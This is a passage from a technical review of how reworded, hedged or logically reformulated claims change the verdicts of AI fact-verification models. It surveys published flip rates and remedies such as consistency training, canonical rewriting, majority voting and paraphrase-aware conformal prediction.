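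Only 10 of 154 accuracy comparisons showed a significant change, and two of those were gains. Three models lost accuracy significantly on at least one measure. The clearest case was Gemma 4 31B, which was right on both versions of the evidence for 61.0% of the original claims and 55.7% of the cautious rewrites. The nonsignificant results do not all show stability. InternVL3-38B fell further on the same rewrites, from 33.8% to 27.3%, but it had judged only about half as many pairs, and the drop was not significant.

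The flip rates show how many changes the accuracy figures conceal. They range from 2.4% to 16.8%, and 145 of the 154 are below 15%. These are the averages over the 11 models:

| Rewriting | Flip rate, supporting evidence | Flip rate, refuting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Improve the fluency | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Match a conference's style | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| Impress reviewers | 10.0% | 11.8% |
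| Sound more cautious | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Insert one decorative word | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Insert one hedging word | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Wu and colleagues did not run the unchanged claims a second time, so it is unknown how often verdicts would change without any rewording. Each verdict is the majority of ten answers, which removes most of the randomness only for claims on which a model is nearly certain. If a model answers "support" with probability 0.6, two sets of ten answers will give different majorities 28% to 46% of the time, depending on how ties count. If a fifth of the claims were like this, chance alone would flip roughly 5% to 9% of all verdicts.

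Adding decorative words to a claim gives a rough estimate of how many verdicts would change if the model were simply rerun on the same claim. In one example, the rewriter changed "46.6% of participants" to "noteworthy 46.6% of participants", which should not affect any verdict. Edits this small flipped 7.2% of verdicts on average. Cautious rewriting flipped 11.1%, so about two-thirds of its flips might have occurred after almost any edit, or after none. Correcting the grammar flipped 8.0%, so it may have had hardly any effect of its own.

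### Does "approximately 46.6%" make the same claim?

Rewording claims more cautiously had the most consistent effect. It raised the average probability of SUPPORTED in all 11 models, by 0.018 to 0.062 when the evidence supported the claim and by 0.024 to 0.090 when the evidence refuted it. Inserting one hedging word also raised the probability for refuted claims in every model, by 0.014 to 0.037.

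Part of this shift may be correct. One original claim is that 46.6% of a study's participants were primary school graduates, and the cautious rewrite changes the figure to "approximately 46.6%". The rewrite is weaker, so evidence that supports the original supports it too. When the table has been altered to refute the original, the right verdict on the rewrite depends on how far the table's figure is from 46.6%. If the table gives 46.9%, the original is false but the rewrite is true, whereas if it gives 64.6%, both are false.

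A model that responds to meaning should therefore be more likely to accept a claim when it is hedged if the gap is small, but not if the gap is large. Sorting the refuted pairs by gap size would test this. The average shift would not, because a model that favors hedged wording regardless of the gap would shift in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues told human annotators that adding "approximately" to a percentage changes a claim's meaning, but they also included "approximately" in their list of hedging words to insert. To check whether such cases explain their result, they removed every rewrite with a hedge just before a number or comparison. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the only verifier they report for this check, the shift on refuted claims fell only from 0.045 to 0.044.

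The filter misses other changes, though. The rewrite about the participants also replaces "were primary school graduates" with "had completed primary school". In a table of education levels, the first phrase usually describes people whose education ended there, while the second also covers people with university degrees. The fluency and conference-style rewrites of this claim make the same change.

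The human check suggests that such problems are fairly common. Four researchers from the team compared 282 rewrites with their originals, and 81.8% of their judgements were that the meaning was the same. Their agreement was 0.25 by kappa and 0.71 by Gwet's AC1, and the two figures differ mostly because "same" was such a frequent answer. But the researchers clearly had different standards for what counted as a change of meaning, since one found a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%.

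The figure of 81.8% is also too high for the full set of rewrites. The filter removed 26.3% of the cautious rewrites because they hedged numbers, and the annotators judged that 78.1% of the remaining ones kept their meaning. If all the removed rewrites count as changes in meaning, as the instructions require, only about 58% of the cautious rewrites kept their meaning.

The remaining changes of meaning could account for the whole average shift of 0.044. Annotators found a change of meaning in about 22% of the cautious rewrites that passed the filter. To produce the shift on their own, these rewrites would each have to raise the probability by about 0.2, which is possible because single rewrites sometimes moved it by 0.9.

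One of those large changes is hard to explain by a difference in meaning. The original claim said that results "indicated" more bacterial categories in clinical samples than in cultures. The rewrite said they "suggested" that "a greater number of" categories "were observed". Qwen3-VL-8B accepted the original in none of ten runs and the rewrite in nine. The evidence supported both versions, so the rewording corrected a wrong verdict.

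A study of ordinary fact-checking claims treats the same edit differently. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* adds "about" to the numbers in true claims and keeps the label "true". Here the hedge did not make models more willing to accept the claim:

| Model | True claims | With "about" added | With numbers as words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.12% | 77.04% | 81.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.71% | 70.80% | 74.65% |
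| Qwen3-32B | 85.55% | 77.44% | 82.30% |

These differences are weak evidence. Only 139 claims had a version with "about", which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, and the first column covers all 264 true claims, including those without such a version. The results for numbers written as words are also compatible with no effect, as in the FEVER test. But accuracy on true claims fell for all three models, when it should have risen if they trusted hedged language.

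The same study shows that a prompted verifier can give consistent verdicts when claims are reworded and still miss a change of meaning. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected only 39.22% of true claims that had been made false by adding a minus sign in front of a number. It rejected 17.00% of claims whose numbers had been replaced with "####". *NumPert* (2025), which introduced these edits, found that both were especially hard for earlier models. The minus-sign result is the clearer failure, because a claim with its number hidden is not really false. NOT ENOUGH INFO would be the better verdict on a three-label task, but that label is unavailable when a model has to choose between true and false.

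### Logical reformulations

The most concerning figure, 60.3%, comes from CRTBench, a set of question families that Gu and Chen built. Each family has an original question and four reformulations, and models answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". The second column of the table gives the share of families in which a model got all five versions right. The other columns give published consistency figures for single types of reformulation.

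| Model | All five right | Passive | Double negation | Contrapositive | Quantifier rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3% | 98.7% | 84.6% | 72.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 85.4% | 98.0% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 98.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 86.6% | 99.0% | 95.4% | 93.4% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.9% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
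| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 94.3% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 83.1% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.0% |

Gu and Chen define the figures for single types of reformulation as the share of families in which both the original and the reformulation were answered correctly. This definition cannot hold for every row, because GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort has a figure of 95.4% but answered only 92.9% of the original questions correctly. The figures seem instead to give the share of families in which the two answers matched, whether right or wrong. If so, subtracting them from 100% gives the flip rate, which ranges from 0.3% to 6.0% for passive rewording.

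Most of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistency would not arise in a test of reworded claims. The model does worst on contrapositives, which usually reword a premise rather than the question. For example, "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the model must still say whether the ground is wet. In a verification task, this would reword the evidence. Another reformulation reverses the correct answer, so the score for all five versions also depends on whether the model detects changes of meaning.

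Claims can also contain double negation, but it is harder to interpret in a question. If the ground is wet, the logically correct answer to "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" is "Yes". In conversation, though, "Is it not the case that ...?" often invites agreement with what follows, and someone who hears it that way will answer "No". The statement "It is not the case that the ground is not wet" doesn't have this second reading, so models might do better on claims than on these questions.

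Some of the reformulations are loosely labelled. The "contrapositive" of a question about whether cats are mammals asks whether someone who denied that cats are mammals would be incorrect. A "passive" version asks whether the ground is "made wet", which adds the idea that something wetted it.

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to claim verification. A model reads several premises and a conclusion and answers "True", "False" or "Unknown", much as a verifier reads evidence and a claim. A program changes the underlying logical formulas using rules that guarantee equivalence, and a language model turns the result back into English.

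The changes to the conclusion add a true statement with "and", a false statement with "or", or two negations. For example, a conclusion about an app's features gained the ending "or five times five equals one". Across 600 pairs, these changes flipped 26.3% of o4-mini's answers, 29.7% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, 39.2% of GPT-5.2's and 40.2% of DeepSeek Reasoner's. Changes to the premises, such as reordering or repeating them, flipped only 10.6% to 21.9%.

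The model common to both tests, o4-mini, changed its answer on about 2% of double negations in CRTBench but on 26.3% of reworded conclusions in the test by Zhou and colleagues. The added truisms and falsehoods may explain part of this difference, but the difficulty of the problems probably matters more. o4-mini answered 98.6% of the unmodified questions correctly in CRTBench and 69.4% in the other test. A model is more likely to change an answer it gave with low confidence, even if the question is not edited. Both studies set the temperature to zero where they could, but o4-mini does not allow this, and neither study reports reruns.

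Faulty rewordings are unlikely to be the main cause of the reported flips. Zhou and colleagues checked 360 of them and found five false alarms, or about 1.4%. This is a minimum, because people read only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged in a first screening. Less formal changes produce many more false alarms. Cho and colleagues read 967 inconsistencies from their own tests of language models and found that only 62% were real faults. Some of the others came from questions with several right answers. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

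### Types of rewording compared

The evidence mostly suggests that ordinary rewordings have small effects. Substituting synonyms and writing numbers as words added about a point to the accuracy losses on FEVER, and putting questions in the passive voice flipped up to 6% of answers. Polishing a scientific sentence flipped slightly more verdicts than inserting a decorative word did. None of these results rules out that a verifier is less stable on hard claims.

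Logical reformulations have larger effects than surface ones, at least on difficult problems, but this pattern does not hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as inconsistent on passive questions (94.0%) as on double negations (93.1%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passives. Gu and Chen conclude that surface rephrasing is easy, but their figures support this much better for the OpenAI models than for the other two.

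None of these tests examined the existential restatement separately. Prompted models may well handle it as easily as the original form, but the results for synonyms and passives do not show that they do.

### Model size

Larger models are not always more consistent when a claim is reworded. In the Qwen3-VL family, the average flip rate in the scientific-claims test fell with size, from 13.4% at 2 billion parameters to 11.3%, 9.9% and 7.8% at 32 billion. In the InternVL3 family, it rose from 6.3% at 2 billion to 8.5% at 8 billion and 9.8% at 38 billion. The smallest InternVL3 model rarely changed its verdict because it accepted almost every claim. Once a larger model starts to distinguish supporting from refuting evidence, it has more borderline verdicts that a rewording can change.

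The size of the probability shifts showed no general pattern across families either. Within Qwen3-VL, changes of tone shifted the probabilities of larger models more, even though their verdicts flipped less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to writing style. Larger models could also be better at detecting that a claim has become stronger or weaker.

Among the OpenAI models in CRTBench, GPT-5.4 was far more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini when neither used extra reasoning. But o4-mini was more consistent than both, so training can matter more than being the larger model in a family.

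The question-answering test in *Hallucination-R1* gives a similar picture under attack. The table shows how often a single paraphrase from the stronger of its two generators overturned a right answer:

| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.12% | 37.60% | 47.97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.80% | 37.31% | 45.51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.64% | 38.05% | 48.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.14% | 49.76% | 41.85% |
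| GPT-5 | 9.91% | 8.34% | 6.20% |

The Qwen models failed almost as often with 32 billion parameters as with 3 billion, but GPT-5 failed much less often than any of the others. The models had to answer without being given evidence, and the weaker ones had learned few of the answers, so their correct answers probably included more lucky guesses, which any paraphrase could change. A verifier given the evidence should be less sensitive to rewording than these figures suggest.

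### Reasoning before answering

More reasoning usually improves accuracy, but its effect on consistency is uneven. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score for all five versions from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 86.6% because a rise from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations offset a fall from 92% to 20% on quantifier families.

The quantifier result comes mainly from wrong abstentions. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 questions in that category. With high reasoning effort it did so 119 times, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 wrong. It also abstained on 24 of the 50 original questions, which means that much of the drop was not caused by rewording. Some abstentions may also have been defensible. In modern logic, "all A are B" does not entail "some A are B", because there may be no A, so a model that reasons strictly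 could abstain when a question assumes the entailment holds.

In claim verification, the same tendency would change SUPPORTED or REFUTED to NOT ENOUGH INFO. If it affected every wording of a claim equally, accuracy would fall but the flip rate would stay low. In CRTBench, however, GPT-5.4 abstained on 38 of the 50 double negations in the category, compared with 24 of the originals, so it also changed its answer more often.

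Prompting a model to think step by step did less than raising its reasoning effort. The prompt changed GPT-5.4-mini's score by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance, and did not change GPT-5.4's. In the FEVER test, step-by-step prompting raised Mistral's accuracy on the original claims from 72.73% to 81.11%, but the drop in accuracy after synonym replacement grew from 3 points to 6. Mistral was still more accurate on the reworded claims with the prompt than without it.

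Zhou and colleagues found that the same instruction raised the flip rate for five of their six models and left it unchanged for o4-mini. The largest increase was for DeepSeek Reasoner, from 20.67% to 29.44%. However, the share of pairs that this model got right both times also rose, from 49.89% to 56.71%, and the share on which it gave the same wrong answer twice fell from 29.44% to 13.85%. Many of the new flips therefore probably came from problems that the model had previously got wrong in both versions and now got right in one.

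### Which generation of models the tests cover

GPT-5.4 Pro is the newest proprietary model in these tests, and the test that included it examined only changes to numbers. The broader study of rewritten claims used open models with at most 38 billion parameters. Gu and Chen collected their answers in April 2026. None of the studies covers the flagship models released in the second half of 2026, and extrapolating to those models is risky because even models from the same period differ greatly.

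The nearest result for a newer model comes from a different task, finding the step where a piece of reasoning went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested language models as judges on this task, with DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrasing the faulty step in 285 records. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy changed by 0.35 points (95% interval −2.70 to 3.50) and GPT-4.1's by 1.40 points (−2.15 to 4.91). Neither judge was measurably worse after the paraphrase, but both were right only about 60% of the time, so many individual answers could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

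## Making verdicts more stable

If a verifier's verdicts change too often when claims are reworded, its developer can retrain the model or change how they use it. Retraining requires access to the model's weights. Rewriting each claim in a standard form, or checking several wordings and combining the verdicts, works with any verifier but slows down every check. Any of these remedies can also make the verifier less sensitive to real changes in meaning.

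### Training on reworded claims

The simplest remedy is data augmentation. The developer rewords each training claim, gives the new version the same evidence and label, and trains the verifier on both versions. Augmenting FEVER this way would add many sentences of the form "There is a ... called ...", which are rare in the original data.

Labels are hard to keep correct when there are too many rewordings for people to read. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* describes a set of 191,817 claims, each restated in two ways. A language model checked whether each restatement still answered the same yes-or-no question as the original. Of the restatements that appealed to an authority, 97.2% passed, compared with 80.8% of those that appealed to a consensus. The check allowed restatements to add information, which is too loose for claim verification. Training on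 faulty rewordings also causes lasting errors in the verifier. If the rewriter deletes "only" and the developer keeps the label, the verifier learns to ignore "only".

There is little evidence that augmentation makes verdicts much steadier. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a small classifier to answer multiple-choice questions from the internal states of a language model, Qwen3-8B. Adding up to six paraphrases of each training question raised accuracy on reworded test questions from 79.80% to 80.38%. Rewording a question still changed the correct answer's score by an average of 0.0574, compared with 0.0596 without the added paraphrases.

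Those paraphrases were similar to the ones in the test, so even this small gain may not carry over to other types of rewording. The repaired system from FEVER 2.0 was no more accurate on claims with replaced words, and Hidey and colleagues attribute its overall gains largely to better retrieval.

A developer can test whether the gains carry over to new types of rewording by leaving one type at a time out of training. For example, they could train on synonyms, passives and reordered clauses, then test on existential restatements. The test should use rewordings of claims that were not in the training data, since the verifier may have memorized the labels of its training claims. The comparison model should train for just as long, with the original claims repeated in place of the rewordings, because extra training alone can raise accuracy.

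Another approach is to weaken the clues that the claim's wording gives about its label. Liu and colleagues describe a method called CLEVER, which trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtracts the second model's output from the first:

score(v) = F(v | c, e) − G(v | c),

where v is a possible verdict, F is the output of the model that sees both claim and evidence, and G is the output of the claim-only model. If the words "did not" make REFUTED more likely whatever the evidence, the subtraction removes much of that effect. CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy by around 10 points on supported and refuted claims from the 2019 FEVER attacks, although it was not designed for those attacks. This is better evidence of a gain on unfamiliar wordings, but the claims included many negations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewording.

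### Training for consistency

In ordinary augmentation, the verifier learns from each wording separately. Consistency training also penalises it for giving different probabilities to two wordings of the same claim. Let p and p′ be the verifier's distributions over the verdicts for c and c′ with the same evidence, and let y be the correct verdict. One possible loss is

L = −log p(y) − log p′(y) + λ · ½ [KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)].

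The first two terms penalise a low probability for the correct verdict. The last term is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the verdict distributions for the original and the rewording are identical. λ sets its weight. If a verifier with two labels gives SUPPORTED a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the rewording, the divergence is about 0.27.

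The divergence is also zero if both probabilities are 0.1, even when SUPPORTED is correct. A model can therefore minimise this term by giving the same answer to every claim. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model for answering yes-or-no questions about medical images, when trained on the divergence alone, learned to give one answer, such as "yes", to all questions. To prevent this, the paper adds a term for accuracy, like the first two terms above.

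With more than two wordings, the loss can include every pair. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) does this for different formulations of the same example, averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs. The number of pairs grows from 1 for two wordings to 15 for six, but the model needs to process each wording only once.

Zeng and Gao (2023), in *Prompt to be Consistent is Better than Self-Consistent?*, trained a fact verifier for consistency without a divergence term. Their method, ProToCo, adds three phrases to the front of each claim and works out the correct verdict for each variant by rule:

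| Verdict on the claim | "It is true that ..." | "It is unclear that ..." | "It is false that ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | REFUTED |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | NOT ENOUGH INFO | SUPPORTED | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| REFUTED | REFUTED | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |

Of ProToCo's claim variants, only "It is true that ..." preserves the claim's meaning. The others train the verifier to change its verdict when it should, so ProToCo is less likely than a pure consistency loss to produce a model that ignores differences in meaning.

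Zeng and Gao started from T-Few, a method for training a 3-billion-parameter language model on very few examples. In one experiment they used four labelled claims for each verdict. In another they used 30 unlabelled claims per class and let the model's own verdict on each claim determine the labels of its variants, so a wrong verdict produced wrong labels. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts:

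| Dataset | Labelled, T-Few | Labelled, ProToCo | Unlabelled, T-Few | Unlabelled, ProToCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.851 | 0.891 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.382 | 0.498 | 0.305 | 0.331 |
| VitaminC (edited Wikipedia text) | 0.489 | 0.520 | 0.400 | 0.386 |

The gain on SciFact is large, but the gain on VitaminC with labels is smaller than the variation between random choices of training claims (a standard deviation of 0.09 for T-Few and 0.05 for ProToCo). On FEVER and VitaminC, the gain also shrank as Zeng and Gao added labelled claims, up to 16 per verdict, so a verifier trained on all of FEVER might benefit little.

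These results also measure accuracy, not how often verdicts flip. ProToCo may well make verdicts more stable, but adding a phrase to the front of a claim is a very limited kind of rewording. The evidence for Lin and colleagues' CCHD has the same gap.

### Putting the claim into a standard form

A developer can keep the same verifier and have a language model rewrite each claim into a standard form first. For a verifier trained on FEVER, a sensible standard is the construction most common in its training data. The rewriter would turn "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" back into "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni".

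If a rewriter turns two wordings of a claim into the same sentence, a verifier without randomness must give them the same verdict, so flips can occur only when the rewritten sentences differ. If 80% of pairs become identical and the verifier flips on 10% of the rest, the overall flip rate is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. But the flip rate will also be low if the rewriter turns claims with different meanings into the same sentence, for example by dropping "only". The developer can detect this by running the rewriter on pairs that differ in meaning and counting how many become identical.

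Human ideas of a clear claim may not match what suits a particular verifier. Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Self-Adaptive Paraphrasing and Preference Learning for Improved Claim Verifiability*, therefore trained a rewriter on a verifier's own results. They had Llama 3 8B turn health claims into artificial tweets, then trained the same type of model to extract the claims again:

1. The rewriter extracts a claim from each tweet.
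2. A verifier judges the extracted claim against human-selected evidence.
3. A program compares the result with that for the previous version of the claim. It prefers the version with the correct verdict or, if both are correct, the one with the more confident verdict.
4. The rewriter trains on these preferences, and the cycle repeats.

The verifier's weighted F1, which averages the scores for each verdict in proportion to how common the verdict is, was 0.34 on the tweets. It rose to 0.40 on the first extracted claims and to 0.43 after several cycles of training the rewriter. A different extraction prompt also reached 0.43 without training. Neither method matched the 0.46 the verifier scored on the original claims, but the trained rewriter beat the other extraction methods on refuted claims.

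Most of the improvement came from extracting the claim, which changes more than its wording. In one example tweet, the writer reports that someone was claiming boiled garlic water cures COVID-19 and asks whether others have heard this. That report can be true even though garlic water doesn't cure COVID-19. Extraction therefore involves choosing which statement to check, and a verifier may be correct to give the tweet and the extracted claim different verdicts.

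The preference rule also rewards correct verdicts even when the rewriter changes the claim's meaning. For example, if the rewriter turns a vague claim into a different one that the evidence clearly refutes, and REFUTED is the correct label, the rule prefers the changed claim. Wührl and Klinger limited how far the rewriter could move from its original behaviour, which reduces this risk, but users should also check that each extracted claim keeps the original meaning.

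### Combining verdicts on several wordings

A system can also reword each claim several times, verify every version and return the most common verdict. Suppose a verifier judges five wordings of the *Bullitt* claim and answers REFUTED three times, NOT ENOUGH INFO once and SUPPORTED once. The majority verdict, REFUTED, is correct, but a user who submitted only one wording might have received one of the wrong verdicts.

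If a verifier with two labels is right on each wording with an independent probability of 0.8, a majority of three is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

With five wordings this rises to 0.942. But a verifier that lacks relevant knowledge or misreads the evidence will often make the same mistake on every wording. Suppose it is wrong on all wordings of 15% of claims, and right with probability 0.94 on each wording of the rest. Its accuracy on a single wording is still about 80%, but a majority of three raises it only to 84%, and adding more wordings can't raise it above 85%. Voting lowers accuracy on claims where the verifier is usually wrong. If it is right on each wording with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.35.

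Models often seem to make the same errors across different wordings of a question. Xin and colleagues averaged their classifier's probabilities over six wordings of each question, and accuracy on reworded questions went from 80.38% to 80.34%. Averaging the language model's own probabilities did not help either, as accuracy went from 65.74% to 65.53%.

Combining answers from several prompts can reduce variation. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 3.53 points when a fact-verification system used a single, randomly chosen prompt for each type of logical question. Combining four prompts cut this by more than half. The experiment varied the prompts but not the claims.

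Even with voting, two people who word a claim differently may still get different verdicts. The system rewords whatever each person submits, so the two votes may use different sets of sentences. If the rewriter stays close to its input, most rewordings of an existential restatement will also be existential, and the verifier may fail on nearly all of them. One way to avoid this is to choose a set of sentence constructions in advance and put every claim into each of them.

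Requiring a unanimous vote gives more protection against people who keep rewording a falsehood. Suppose each wording of a false claim has an independent 10% chance of passing as SUPPORTED. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 88%. If the system accepts a claim only when three wordings all pass, the chance after 20 attempts falls to 2%. However, a true claim with a 95% chance of passing on each wording then passes only 86% of the time. If the errors are shared across wordings, a unanimous vote gives much less protection.

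### Paraphrase-aware conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible verdicts instead of a single one, and the set is larger when the model is less certain. It uses labelled calibration claims to choose a threshold so that the set contains the correct verdict at least a target share of the time, such as 90%, as long as new claims resemble the calibration claims.

Xin and colleagues adapted this method to rewording. For a claim x and a possible verdict y, they generate m paraphrases x′ and calculate

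S(x, y) = (1/m) Σ (1 − P(y | x′)),

where P comes from the small classifier trained on the language model's internal states. The score S is low when the classifier considers y probable across the paraphrases. The prediction set contains every verdict whose score is at or below the threshold. For 90% coverage, the threshold is roughly the score that 90% of the correct verdicts in the calibration data do not exceed.

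In a preliminary experiment, they tested this on FEVER with Qwen3-8B and two labels, true and false. The table shows coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct verdict:

| Method | Original claims | Only test claims reworded | All claims reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, model's own probabilities | 93.7% | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| Several wordings, model's own probabilities averaged | 93.7% | 90.7% | 89.4% |
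| Several wordings, trained classifier | 94.0% | 91.2% | 90.5% |

In all three rows, nearly every set contained exactly one verdict, so coverage here is essentially accuracy. Rewording the test claims lowered it by 3.2 points for the single-wording method and 2.8 points for the paraphrase-aware one, a difference of only 0.4 points. The single-wording method's coverage also differs by 0.8 points between the two conditions with reworded test claims. With one verdict per set, the calibration claims should make almost no difference, so this gap is probably noise, and it is as large as the paraphrase-aware method's lead when all claims are reworded.

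The experiment also did not test the main attraction of conformal prediction, which is that it can warn the user by returning both verdicts. Qwen3-8B was already right on more than 90% of the original claims, so it could meet the 90% target without doing this. A 99% target would probably have forced the method to return both verdicts for some claims, and would have shown whether those were the claims whose verdicts flip when reworded.

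On five sets of multiple-choice questions, where the prediction sets were larger, Xin and colleagues counted how many answers entered or left the set after rewording. With the trained classifier, averaging over six wordings reduced these changes from 0.203 to 0.171 per question. With the language model's own probabilities, averaging increased them from 0.356 to 0.579 and lowered coverage to 86%, below the 90% target. Averaging over rewordings is therefore not a safe default when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

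The method is also slow. Generating and checking six wordings took 23 to 83 times as long as checking one. On one set of questions, two wordings gave almost the same set size as six (1.92 answers against 1.88), so a developer should try a small number first. The coverage guarantee does not extend to arbitrary rewordings that appear only after calibration, and a system open to the public will receive such rewordings.

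### Keeping sensitivity to real changes

The main objection to all these remedies is that a verifier trained to ignore wording may also ignore changes in meaning, such as an added "not" or a different date. A falling flip rate would not reveal this problem.

VitaminC can help to detect the problem. As Zeng and Gao describe it, the dataset uses revisions of Wikipedia to pair each claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, one that supports the claim and one that refutes it. A tester can add a rewording and a negation of each claim. Here is an invented example in which one version of the evidence contains the wrong year:

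| Claim | Evidence gives 1968 | Evidence gives 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullitt came out in 1968. | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |
| It was in 1968 that Bullitt came out. | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |
| Bullitt did not come out in 1968. | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |

A verifier that is sensitive to wording will give different verdicts in the first two rows. One that ignores the date will give the same verdict in both columns, and one that ignores "not" will give the same verdicts in the third row as in the first. The tester should run all six combinations before and after applying a remedy. If the flip rate falls from 10% to 4% while the share of missed changes stays at 15%, the remedy has worked. If that share rises to 30%, the verifier has probably become more stable by using less of the information in the claim or the evidence.

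The results for ProToCo suggest that this trade-off exists but can be avoided. Without labels, consistency training slightly lowered the score on VitaminC while raising it on the other two datasets. Zeng and Gao suspect that consistency training alone does not teach a model to distinguish between pieces of evidence as similar as those in VitaminC. With four labelled claims per verdict, the score on VitaminC rose, though not by a clear margin.

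Training data should therefore include changes of meaning as well as rewordings. CrossAug, a method from Liu and colleagues, generates negated claims and modifies the evidence to create contrasting training pairs. It did better than two methods that only reduce the influence of biased training examples. The tests did not measure the effect of rewording, but the same data could be combined with paraphrases to teach the verifier that "film" can replace "movie" but 1986 cannot replace 1968.

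Standard forms and voting need the same test, even though they leave the verifier unchanged. If a rewriter drops a negation from one wording in five, the majority vote will rarely change, but if it drops the negation from most wordings, the verdict will be stable and wrong.

### When a verdict stays unstable

Some verdicts will still change after any of these remedies. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that even Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine much stronger than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

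A system can withhold its verdict when rewordings of a claim get conflicting verdicts, since the conflict does not show which one is wrong. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a rule for question answering in which the system generates one answer, samples several more, and returns the first only if at least half of the others agree with it. For claim verification, the extra answers can be verdicts on rewordings. A developer can set the required level of agreement by using labelled claims to measure how many errors remain at each level and how many verdicts the system withholds.

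Suppose a verifier is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 claims. When it checks five wordings of each claim, its verdicts disagree for 1,200 claims, including 500 of those it got wrong. If people review those 1,200, the error rate among the remaining 8,800 is 5.7%, compared with 10% across all the claims. The other 500 errors remain because the verifier made them on every wording, so agreement between wordings doesn't justify skipping other checks.

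The system should give an unstable verdict a separate label, such as "verdict uncertain", rather than NOT ENOUGH INFO, because the evidence may be enough to settle the claim. If a person takes over, they should see the evidence, all the wordings and the verdict on each. They should first check whether the wordings mean the same thing. The verdict may have changed because a rewording was faulty or because the original claim was ambiguous, as with the two films called *Crash*.
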